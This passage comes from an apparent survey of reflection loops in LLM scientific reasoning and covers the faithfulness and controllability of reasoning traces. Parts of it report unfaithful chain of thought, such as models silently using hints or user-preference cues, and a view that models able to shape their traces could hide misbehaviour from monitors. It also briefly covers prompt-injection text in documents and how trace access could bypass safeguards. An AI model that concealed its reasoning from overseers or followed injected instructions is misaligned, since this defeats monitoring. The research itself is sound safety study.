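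That advice has a limit, because some problems need more reasoning than a model can do in one call. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which require full proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per call, and it almost always used them all on its first attempt. The loop has these steps:

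1. The model writes a proof, with instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer.
2. A second call reviews and improves the proof, which also gives the model a fresh allowance of reasoning tokens.
3. A separate prompt makes the model act as a grader. It lists critical errors and gaps in the justification but must not repair them.
4. An optional call removes mistaken objections from the list.
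5. The model revises the proof, and the program returns to step 3.

The program accepts a proof only if it passes the grader's check five times in a row. If the grader misses an error 30% of the time and the checks are independent, all five will miss it only 0.2% of the time. An error that the grader consistently fails to recognise would still get through.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. The evaluation group MathArena had earlier let each model choose the best of 32 solutions it wrote, and they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. MathArena also tested the loop on a 2025 university competition held after the loop's code became public. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it.

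The loop beats the demanding 32-solution baseline by a large margin, but the two didn't use the same amount of computation. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure as many times as they needed to get a correct solution, and they don't report how many runs or tokens that took. Their first solutions to two of the problems also used hints, such as a suggestion to try induction, and solving those problems without hints took more computation.

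Reflection loops suit proofs for two reasons. First, a reader can check each step of a proof without being able to find it, and self-correction worked under that condition in the controlled experiments. Second, majority voting isn't available, because two correct proofs rarely share the same text and a program can't simply count matching answers. Many scientific tasks, such as designing an experiment or explaining a result, also have no short answer to count, but few can be checked as strictly as a proof.

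On present evidence, reflection loops supplement reasoning training but don't replace it. No equal-cost test covered here shows an ordinary model with a reflection loop matching a strong reasoning model on hard questions. The best results come from loops built around a reasoning model, which Microsoft's newer version of CLIO uses by default. Users gain little by avoiding these models, since the developer has already paid for the training. A loop around an ordinary model still makes sense when a user can't access a reasoning model, or when the loop can use scored examples to find what its instructions lack.

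## Tests of whether the record explains the answer

The case for reflection loops rests on explanation as well as accuracy. Microsoft says that CLIO explains its answers better than a reasoning model does, which could justify a loop even where it costs more. A scientist might want the record of a loop's work to be readable enough to follow the argument, to state faithfully what determined the answer, or to warn when the answer is likely to be wrong.

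A loop's output can be readable, faithful to how the model reached its answer, or useful for catching mistakes without being all three. For example, a loop might answer that a cell's oxygen consumption falls when a drug blocks ATP synthase, and its record might describe the build-up of the proton gradient. That record is readable, but the model may have recalled the answer from a textbook and added the mechanism afterwards. A record can also describe bad reasoning faithfully without helping a non-expert notice the problem. A score that reliably predicted mistakes would be useful even if it didn't explain the answer.

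Loops do best on readability. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives users of its o-series and GPT-5.5 only summaries of the model's reasoning. Anthropic has a setting that returns the full text, while Google shows it in one of its consoles but not through its API. A user who runs a loop around an ordinary model such as GPT-4.1 can save every draft, critique and verdict. Much of this advantage disappears when the loop calls a reasoning model, because the model's developer may hide the chain of thought within each call.

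### When only text passes between calls

The best argument that a loop's record is faithful comes from how the program works. While a model writes one long answer, it can draw on its internal state at every earlier token as well as on the words themselves, so information can pass from one step to the next without appearing in the text. Between separate calls, only text passes. Let $a$ be everything that happened inside the first call, $m$ the message it returned, $q$ the rest of the second call's prompt, and $y$ the second call's output. Then

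$$P(y \mid q, m, a) = P(y \mid q, m)$$

The first call can affect the second only through the message passed between them, so a record of all the messages captures every way one call could influence another.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a simple version of this idea. One test question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. A program could ask the model for the size of each band in a separate call, then pass both numbers to a final call. The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single call.

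| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a bias | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Higher sensitivity means that the final answer depends more on the written reasoning. Most of the improvement on inserted mistakes came from the format of subquestions and answers, since it appeared even within one call. Separate calls did more to reduce bias, such as the bias caused by a wrong answer the user suggests. A call given only "How many members did Guster have?" isn't influenced by a suggestion in the original question. Accuracy was about four points lower with separate calls. The experiment used an early Claude model and involved no criticism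 or revision, so it supports the argument for separate calls but not for reflection.

The argument is limited because the equation describes only what passes between calls, and how the second call turns $q$ and $m$ into $y$ remains hidden. Both calls also use the same weights and may see the original question. If the question triggers a mistaken belief in the model, that belief can shape both calls without appearing in a message. In CLIO, the branches have separate contexts, but the call that combines them also receives the state they started from, which at the top level is the question.

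CLIO's belief graph is one step further from the reasoning because GPT-4.1 extracts the claims and writes the summaries from the traces. The final step uses parts of the graph as input, but a user can't tell from the graph which claims affected the answer.

### Editing a message and running the loop again

To test whether a message affected a particular answer, a user can change that message, keep everything else the same, and rerun the later calls to see whether the answer changes. Because sampling involves chance, the user also needs several reruns with no edit and several with a rewording that keeps the meaning. If replacing a claim about the proton gradient with a false one changes the answer in 40% of reruns, and the answer changes in only 5% of reruns with a rewording or no edit, the claim matters. If all three rates are about 5%, the loop would have given the same answer without that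 claim.

The method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them, paraphrased them or replaced them with dots. One model's answer to a percentage problem depended on the written steps. In the problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, so 7.2% of the population had at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% partway through the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and switched its choice from 7.2% to 4.67%.

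Lanham and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short changed more than 60% of answers on algebra problems but fewer than 10% on three sets of school science questions, which the model could mostly answer without any reasoning. Similarly, reasoning models often settle on an answer and then write reflections that confirm it. Those reflections can look careful but have no effect on the result. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which is reassuring for readers of the record because it suggests that the useful information was in the meaning and not in some hidden pattern of words.

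Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, ran this test on messages between model calls. In their system, one call answers a question from a set of documents and explains its reasoning. A second call receives the documents, the answer and the explanation, judges whether the answer is supported, and gives a final answer. For 400 questions from three collections, they changed only the explanation. The table shows how often the second call's output then differed from its output with the original. The ranges cover the three collections, and the first row gives the average.

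| Change to the explanation | Verdict on support changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| None, simply rerun | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Harmless rewording | 1–4% | 0–1% |
| Explanation removed | 3–14% | 1–3% |
| Wrong name, date or place | 34–55% | 2–15% |
| Reasoning that points to another answer | 35–51% | 9–30% |

The explanation clearly affected how the second call judged the proposed answer, but it had much less effect on the answer the call gave. This was partly because the call could copy the proposed answer. When Zhang and Wu withheld that answer in a test on 100 questions, false explanations changed 13% to 22% of answers, still far below the 50% to 60% of verdicts they changed. In a loop where a bad verdict triggers a revision, even a message that affects only the verdict could change the final result, so the test has to cover the whole loop.

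The prompt and the model also mattered. False explanations changed only 10% to 22% of verdicts when the prompt did not include an instruction to check the explanation, and 2% to 8% when DeepSeek-R1 made the judgement. Zhang and Wu suggest that a reasoning model may work out for itself what support the documents give. That protects it against bad messages, but the messages a user reads may then have had little to do with the outcome. Updating a loop with a stronger model could therefore improve its answers but make its record less faithful.

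The task matters too. In Self-Refine, vague advice did much more harm to rewritten text than to code.

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test of reflection over many tasks. They studied four systems in which a frozen model stores its experience and uses it on later tasks. Some of the stored text is a raw record of what the model did, and some consists of condensed lessons like those in Reflexion. They emptied, scrambled or replaced each kind of text and measured how well the systems then performed.

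Damaging the raw records usually hurt performance, but damaging the lessons usually didn't. One of the systems, ReasoningBank, stores only lessons. Removing them made it worse at web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or strings of symbols made little difference. The presence of a lesson seems to have helped more than its content. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, the model was about equally sensitive to damage in both kinds of text. Zhao and colleagues say a model can often answer such knowledge questions from its pretraining, with little use of stored experience.

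Zhao and colleagues mostly report success rates, which can stay the same while some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Even so, the result suggests that a loop's lessons or summaries may not be the reasons for what it did next.

Stored lessons can also have a strong effect. *Honest Lying* examined 121 lessons that Reflexion wrote in 16 household tasks where it was stuck, and none of them named the object the model had to find. Two tasks that took seven or eight attempts with the stored lessons took one attempt without them. Here the record helped determine the model's behaviour, and a reader who knew the task could have seen from the lessons what was going wrong.

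None of these experiments involves editing the messages of a loop like CLIO while it works on a single science question. Cheng and colleagues don't report such a test either, although CLIO's design would make it easy to run. Microsoft also proposes editing beliefs as one way for users to control CLIO.

### What a model leaves out of its reasoning

Researchers can edit a message to test whether it affects the answer, but this can't reveal an influence that doesn't appear in any message. They look for such influences by deliberately adding them to prompts. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used misleading cues, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

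In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models. They used six kinds of hint and counted only the questions where the hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace is not a sign that the model disclosed the hint.

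Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions, 198 of them from GPQA Diamond. The models mentioned the hints in 70% of cases on average, ranging from 40% to 90%. They mentioned 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of those presented as the model's own previous answer. The second type matters more for loops, because a loop regularly shows a model its previous answer.

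These percentages depend heavily on the method. R1 scored 75% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its earlier score. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of mentioning a hint. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the share that models mentioned was 54% according to one automatic judge and 97% according to another procedure applied to the same traces. Such tests are better for showing that models omit hints than for measuring how often they do.

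Young also searched the reasoning and the final response separately for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the responses. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The word search was crude, but that can't explain such a wide gap. Many loops pass on only the response from each call. If the underlying model is a reasoning model, the record of such a loop will omit the text most likely to include any mention of what influenced the answer.

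Newer models still leave simple hints out of their written reasoning. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on GPQA questions that each model could usually answer. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. A complex hint required a calculation, such as adding the positions of X and D in the alphabet, dividing by 4 and taking the remainder. Counting from A = 0, the sum is 23 + 3 = 26 and the remainder is 2, which corresponds to option C.

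When given a simple hint, GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer when given no hint. With complex hints, the difference was only 5 points. The other models showed smaller effects with simple hints, and for most of them the effect was close to zero with complex hints. Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it nearly always wrote out the calculation. GPT-5.5's score may be too high, because OpenAI normally releases only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a summary can omit a hint that appears in the full trace.

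Dhoot and colleagues were testing a 2025 argument by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind that if a model can't do a calculation without writing it down, the calculation has to appear in the trace. This gives readers a reason to trust the trace on scientific problems that take many steps, such as following a disease through a family. They have less reason to trust it when an answer depends on a single remembered fact, because the model can use the fact, or a prejudice about it, without writing any steps.

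Where an influence enters the prompt also affects whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, gave 15 models information about a user's opinions, for example on resettling refugees, placing identical text either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. When the answer followed the user's opinion, the reasoning was less likely to mention that the answer had been adapted if the information came from a tool. This held for all 15 models, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points.

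A related gap, in how often models silently adopted the opinion, narrowed in only seven of the models when they were told to attribute information to its source. In four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about information in the user's message. The test concerned opinions, not science, but loops for laboratory work also get much of their information from tools, so a prompt that asks the model to cite its sources may not be enough to make the record complete.

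*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can omit a hint and still explain part of the answer. If a model eliminates two options by sound reasoning and then uses a hint to choose among the rest, the trace is incomplete but still explains why the model rejected those two. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also justify answers without stating the bias behind them when the prompts are ordinary questions without planted hints.

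These results apply to each call inside a loop, since a call in a loop works like any other. They may overstate the faithfulness of the version of CLIO in the HLE tests, which used GPT-4.1, an ordinary model, because the 2025 study found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than ordinary ones. Separate calls can keep a misleading cue out of some branches, as in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, but only if the program doesn't copy the cue into every prompt.

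### How closely CLIO's reasoning resembles human explanations

Cheng and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that users can trust CLIO's record. One is that its traces resemble the explanations written by HLE's question writers. To compare them, they used a model to convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then reduced each embedding to two numbers and plotted them. They report that CLIO's traces were closer to the human explanations than GPT-4.1's, after extra sampling on the 34 questions CLIO had answered correctly. However, they show only one question, from immunology, which GPT-4.1 could also answer, and give no average distance for the rest.

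Even a large difference would be weak evidence of faithfulness. Similar embeddings mean that two texts cover similar subjects in similar terms. "The gradient builds up, so consumption falls" and "the gradient builds up, so consumption rises" would probably have similar embeddings, though one is wrong. A model can also reach an answer in some other way and then reproduce the human explanation of why it is correct. The comparison is better evidence that scientists would find CLIO's traces familiar and readable.

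### Uncertainty as a warning

Microsoft made CLIO's uncertainty flags adjustable because systems of this kind tend to raise too many. Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty was informative. They used prompts to extract from finished traces how uncertain the reasoning was at each point and whether CLIO had dealt with earlier doubts, then looked for patterns that separated right answers from wrong ones.

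In the immunology examples, uncertainty tended to fall before right answers and rise before wrong ones. Its direction was more informative than its level. Uncertainty rose sharply several times before one right answer, but CLIO then resolved it, while another answer was wrong even though uncertainty was low almost throughout. In another wrong case, uncertainty fluctuated but rose overall, and CLIO still gave an answer.

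They report these statistical results:

| Questions | Measure | Pattern | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | Share of doubts resolved | Higher for right answers | 0.0002 | 0.51 |
| Neuroscience | Trend in uncertainty | Downward for right answers | 0.0004 | 0.61 |
| All biology and medicine | Uncertainty at the start | Higher for right answers | 0.011 | 0.17 |
| All biology and medicine | Range of uncertainty | Wider for right answers | 0.041 | 0.14 |

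The neuroscience results are stronger, but Cheng and colleagues don't list either measure among their findings for all subjects combined. They suggest that the uneven mix of multiple-choice and open questions may have skewed the pooled analysis. The pooled results would also be odd warning signs of a wrong answer, since they link right answers with more initial doubt.

The four measures in the table and HLE's 13 biology and medicine subjects allow 52 tests, and two or three would fall below 0.05 by chance, even if uncertainty were uninformative. A standard correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.001. Both neuroscience results pass it, and the stronger one would still pass with up to 200 tests. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many tests they ran.

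A more serious problem may be that many of the runs came from the same questions. If the effect sizes are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an effect of 0.61 with a p-value of 0.0004 requires roughly 140 runs or more. The HLE set has only 17 neuroscience questions, so each would have supplied about eight runs. Eight runs on one easy question may all end in the right answer with falling uncertainty, which is much weaker evidence than the same pattern on eight different questions. An analysis that treats every run as independent will produce p-values that are too small.

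The effect's size also limits its practical value. On the same assumption, and if the distributions are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen wrong run would have a more upward trend than a randomly chosen right one 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the pooled results, the figures are about 55% and 54%. If Cheng and colleagues used a rank-based measure instead, the 67% would be about 80%.

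CLIO answered 4 of the 17 neuroscience questions correctly, or about 24%. Suppose a program flags every run whose trend is above the midpoint between the two groups. In 100 runs at that accuracy, it would flag about 47 of the 76 wrong answers and 9 of the 24 right ones. Of the 44 unflagged answers, 29 would be wrong. About a third of the unflagged answers would therefore be right, which is better than 24% but still far too low for a scientist to rely on.

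A model that expresses doubt more often doesn't necessarily give better warning of its errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their responses, compared with 4% to 28% for ordinary models, but the two groups' confidence was about equally calibrated. Similarly, EvoResearcher's confidence threshold had failed because the model reported high confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

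CLIO's measure could still be useful, since it tracks changes in doubt over a whole run rather than relying on a single statement of confidence. To find out, researchers would need to fix the prompts, the measure and the threshold in advance, apply them to new questions, and count how many right and wrong answers they flag. Cheng and colleagues report no such test.

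## Tests of how far users can steer the reasoning

A scientist who finds a wrong claim in a loop's record will want to correct it and get a better answer. A user may also want to set how much the system thinks, choose the procedure it follows, or decide when it should stop and ask for help. CLIO has a setting for each of these, but its published tests provide little evidence of how well the settings work.

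| Kind of control | What CLIO offers | What the CLIO tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| How much it thinks | A depth limit, a confidence threshold and a choice of how many runs to merge | Accuracy with and without merged runs |
| Which procedure it follows | A choice of technique, such as the scientific method | One technique, with no comparison |
| What it believes partway through | Editing a belief and rerunning from that point | Nothing |
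| When it asks for help | A threshold for raising uncertainty flags | Patterns of uncertainty in finished traces |

Cheng and colleagues report no study with users. They suggest that a scientist could stop a run whose uncertainty keeps swinging and restart it in a better direction, but they leave tests of steering a run partway through to future work. Most of the evidence on user control therefore comes from other systems.

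### How much the system thinks

The model can't exceed CLIO's depth limit because the program enforces it. The confidence threshold is a weaker control, as it was in EvoResearcher, because it depends on numbers the model reports. Cheng and colleagues say only this about the effect on accuracy: depth and temperature "appear to influence overall performance" and need more study.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared an enforced limit on reasoning length with a limit stated in the prompt. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces, then controlled its reasoning with a method called budget forcing. If the reasoning gets too long, the program inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. If the model starts to end its reasoning too soon, the program blocks the marker and adds "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two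 r's in "raspberry", and after "Wait" it recounted and found three.

Budget forcing kept the model within its limit in all five test runs. When the prompt stated a token limit, the model stayed within it in two of five. A limit on the number of reasoning steps worked in only three of five, partly because the model made its steps longer when it was allowed fewer.

Users could control the length of the reasoning exactly, but longer reasoning improved scores only slightly. Extending it raised the number of 2024 AIME problems solved from 15 (50%) to 17 (57%). Adding "Wait" twice produced about four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond and none on MATH-500. The AIME score levelled off after about six extensions, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

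*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) controls how often a reasoning model reflects. It splits each reasoning trace into steps at blank lines and labels a step as reflection if it contains a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". In an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, these steps made up 23% of the reasoning tokens on GSM8K and 36% on MATH-500.

The method then looks for a difference in the model's internal activity. Let $z(s)$ be the list of numbers that one part of the model produces at the first token of step $s$, $R$ the set of reflection steps and $N$ the set of other steps. The reflection direction is the difference between the two averages:

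$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{s \in R} z(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{s \in N} z(s)$$

When the model answers a new question, the program adds $\lambda d$ to $z$ at the first token of every step. A negative $\lambda$ makes reflection rarer and a positive one makes it more common. Doing this at every token damages the text when $\lambda$ is large, because each altered token affects those after it.

The table shows the change in reasoning tokens and in accuracy (in percentage points) at the strongest suppression Yan and colleagues report, $\lambda = -0.96$.

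| Model | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama, 8B | −48.5% | −1.8 | −31.6% | −3.8 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | −43.2% | −0.1 | −32.2% | −2.2 |
| QwQ, 32B | −32.4% | −0.1 | −20.9% | −0.3 |

The 43.2% saving that Yan and colleagues highlight, with accuracy preserved, is the 14B model's result on easy arithmetic. The weakest model lost more accuracy, including 6.4 points on professional accounting questions and 7.7 on school computer science. On MATH-500, it lost 6.8 points on problems it usually solved 50% to 80% of the time, but only 0.2 on those it usually failed. The first group had only 41 problems, but the pattern suggests that reflection matters most when a problem is near the limit of a model's ability.

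Increasing reflection by setting $\lambda$ to +0.48 more than doubled the 8B model's token use on GSM8K but raised its score by only 0.2 points, which fits Kang and colleagues' results.

### Which procedure it follows

Microsoft steered CLIO to follow the scientific method on HLE but published no score for any other technique, so the effect of that choice is unknown. A loop's program can enforce the order of the model calls, for example by prompting for a hypothesis before prompting for a test of it. Within each call, the procedure is only an instruction, and the model may not follow it.

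Reasoning models often ignore instructions about their reasoning. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight models on 300 questions, 73 of them from GPQA Diamond. Each question came with an instruction that a program could check, such as to reason in French, stay under a word limit or avoid commas. On average, the models complied in 15.6% of their reasoning traces. They complied 57.3% of the time when the same instructions applied to reasoning written in the visible response.

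The best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 25.0% in its trace and 78.7% in its response. No model followed an instruction to reason in capital letters or in JSON, a structured data format. DeepSeek-R1 always used the requested language, but the lowest language scores were just over 27%, about what a model would get by always reasoning in English, since 14 of the 52 language instructions specified English.

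Models follow instructions more often in their visible responses than in their reasoning traces, which indirectly supports Microsoft's claim. A loop around an ordinary model such as GPT-4.1 puts all its written reasoning in visible responses. But the instructions in this test concerned form, and it is harder to check whether a model follows a scientific procedure. The advantage also shrinks if the loop calls a reasoning model.

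Kwon and colleagues found that compliance tended to be lower on harder question sets. They also tried a short reflection loop, in which a program checked the trace, sent the model a message if it had failed, and let it try again. Compliance rose by 16.6 points on average but stayed below 45% for every model. A second try with no feedback would have added at most about 13 points at the original success rate, so the message itself may have helped only a little. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on compliant traces raised its compliance from 11% to 27% and lowered its accuracy from 77% to 73%.

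Training models to reason may be part of the cause. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, gave 23 reasoning models 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three instructions about the response. The best model followed every instruction on 50.7% of the problems. They then trained several Qwen models, and the table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | All instructions followed | Mathematics accuracy |
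|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for using reasoning tags | 14.5% | 24.8% |

These figures support a trade-off, but the model followed few instructions even before training. In the smallest model, reinforcement learning alone reduced compliance only from 10.0% to 9.5%, a difference of two problems. The results are therefore weak evidence of how training affects a model that already follows instructions well.

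Longer reasoning also reduced compliance. Fu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the instruction ends up too far from the answer, so they tried repeating it at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then followed all its instructions on 59.3% of problems instead of 43.8%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A loop can repeat an instruction in every prompt, but this result suggests that doing so could lower accuracy.

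The problem also occurs when reasoning is prompted rather than trained. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that prompting for a chain of thought can make a model worse at following instructions, apparently by reducing its attention to them. A loop that has an ordinary model write long passages of reasoning could have the same problem.

Newer models still have trouble controlling their reasoning traces. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Chen, McCarthy and colleagues did this work with OpenAI, which said it would track the measure in its models from GPT-5.4 onwards.

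They regard low control as desirable, because a model that could shape its trace at will could hide signs of misbehaviour from anyone monitoring it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* makes the same case. This view conflicts with what Microsoft offers scientists. If a model readily reasons however a user asks, its reasoning is easier to direct but may be less useful as evidence of what the model would otherwise have done.

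Writing directly into the reasoning trace gives more control than putting an instruction in the prompt. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a program that inserts a first-person sentence at the start of the reasoning, such as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." On IFEval, a test with about 500 prompts containing checkable instructions, this raised compliance by 3.0 to 6.7 points in four reasoning models. The model with the largest gain scored only 1.9 points higher than it did with a reminder in the user's prompt, so most of its improvement came from just repeating the instruction.

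The method helped more when a document contained instructions that the model was supposed to ignore. A 32B Qwen model distilled from R1 ignored 50.2% of these instructions with an inserted sentence about which instructions to follow, up from 34.8% without it. The sentence had almost no effect on the model's main task. This matters for loops that read web pages, since a page could contain text intended to redirect the model.

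Reflection can change behaviour much more when the rule is easy to check. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) tests Progressive Self-Reflection, a loop in which a model monitors its output for harmful content and corrects it while answering. The share of attacks that produced harmful output fell from 77.5% to 5.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 44.4% to 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. The weights stayed fixed, and the models did as well as before on summarising, general knowledge and mathematics.

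Each round of reflection takes extra computation. Phan and colleagues reduce this with a small predictor that estimates how many rounds an input needs, so that harmless requests get fewer checks. Their result shows that a loop can reliably impose a rule, though the designer chose the rule and the model could probably recognise a violation. A rule such as "consider every plausible mechanism" gives the model much less to check against.

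### What it believes partway through

CLIO's most distinctive form of control is letting users edit a belief and rerun the reasoning from that point. For the question about ATP synthase, a scientist could replace "the cell must respire harder" with "the proton gradient builds up" and have CLIO redo only the reasoning that followed. The program can guarantee that later prompts include the new text, but not that the model's answer will be faithful to it. Whether the edit improves the answer also depends on the scientist being right.

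The timing of an edit may matter. In tests with unsafe requests, *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* found that inserting a sentence midway through the reasoning or near its end worked less well than inserting it at the start. The paper suggests that a model becomes harder to redirect after reasoning at length in one direction. CLIO could avoid some of this problem because it can discard everything after the edited point, whereas inserting a sentence leaves the earlier reasoning in place.

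*VERS* (2026) tests a different kind of edit. The system describes a model's internal state in words, lets someone change the description, and converts the change back into a small shift in the state. In 200 correct traces, an edit that added doubt at ordinary points raised the share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. Just before a "Wait", an edit in favour of continuing lowered the share from 96.5% to 74.2%. Random shifts of the same size had no such effects, so the meaning of the edit mattered. The test measured only the next paragraph, which can change without changing the final answer.

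Studies with people are rare. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Hippo that displays DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a tree. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part, and R1 then writes its answer from the revised reasoning. Sixteen people used both Hippo and a plain version in which they could edit the reasoning as ordinary text. They worked on two personal dilemmas, including whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food, and rated each system on a seven-point scale.

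| Rating | Plain editable text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the reasoning | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |

The study included nine ratings, so a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. The results for control and making sense of the reasoning meet that threshold, but the result for confidence does not. Since both versions allowed editing, the improvement in perceived control came from how Hippo presented the reasoning and invited changes. With the plain version, only four people typed in their own views or experiences, and one said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start."

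Feeling in control doesn't mean a user gets a better answer, and personal dilemmas have no correct answer to score against. The closest thing to a scientific test was a follow-up session in which a computational neuroscientist used Hippo to ask how the brain transfers memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex. The neuroscientist found it engaging to add their own questions to the tree, but partway through wanted to skip to the answer.

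*Vis-CoT* (2025) measured accuracy when users removed faulty steps from a graph of the model's reasoning and added new premises. Accuracy rose by up to 24 points over versions without a person, on tests that included GSM8K. This shows that a model can use good corrections. But a person who spots a wrong step in a school arithmetic problem can probably solve the problem too, so the gain partly reflects the person's own ability. A fairer baseline would give the same person the question and the model's answer, but no way to edit the reasoning.

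A useful test of CLIO would give scientists questions that neither they nor the system can reliably answer alone. Some scientists would edit CLIO's beliefs during a run, and others would spend the same time commenting on a finished answer. Chemists have since guided CLIO between rounds of a laboratory campaign, but that is closer to commenting on finished work than to editing beliefs mid-run.

### When it asks for help

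Users can adjust how readily CLIO flags uncertainty, and can have it ask for help instead of trying to resolve the uncertainty itself. A good setting would catch most errors without interrupting too often, but Cheng and colleagues' results don't show what that setting is.

The Hippo study suggests that asking users for input matters more than letting them edit the reasoning. In Hippo, GPT-4o marks places where the user's preferences or experience would help, and the program pauses there for a reply. All 16 participants replied when asked, but they rarely edited the reasoning unprompted. Before the study, nine of them rarely looked at a model's reasoning and two never did. A scientist who can edit any belief may likewise leave most of them alone unless the system points one out.

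A system can also ask for input too often. An early version of Hippo stopped at every step, which demanded too much attention, and users became frustrated when different branches led to almost the same question. Pang and colleagues responded by asking only at selected points and removing near-duplicates. Even then, one person took repeated requests for confirmation as a sign that the model was "not that good". Hippo's users could answer its questions easily because they were about their own lives, whereas a scientist may be no better than CLIO at judging whether a proposed mechanism is correct.

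A model's internal activity could help decide when to ask it to reflect. Yan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model's GSM8K answer was right, using activity along the reflection direction. Given one right and one wrong answer, the classifier would rank the right one higher 85% of the time for the 14B model, 77% for the 8B model and 56% for QwQ, compared with 50% by chance. The method requires the model's weights and a set of questions with known answers.

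### What access each method needs

How much control users have depends partly on what the model's developer allows.

| Method | What it changes | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and reflection loops | Text sent to each call | An ordinary text interface |
| Thinking Intervention | Text inside the reasoning trace | Permission to write in the trace |
| Budget forcing | When the reasoning ends | Control over the tokens as the model writes them |
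| ReflCtrl and VERS | Internal activity | The model's weights |

Apart from prompting, a reflection loop is the only method here that works with any hosted model, which is an advantage for scientists who use one. Some developers of reasoning models offer coarser budget control through effort settings, but most don't let users write in the reasoning trace. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* points out that giving the public this access could make it easier to bypass a model's safeguards, so developers have a reason to withhold it even from users who would benefit.

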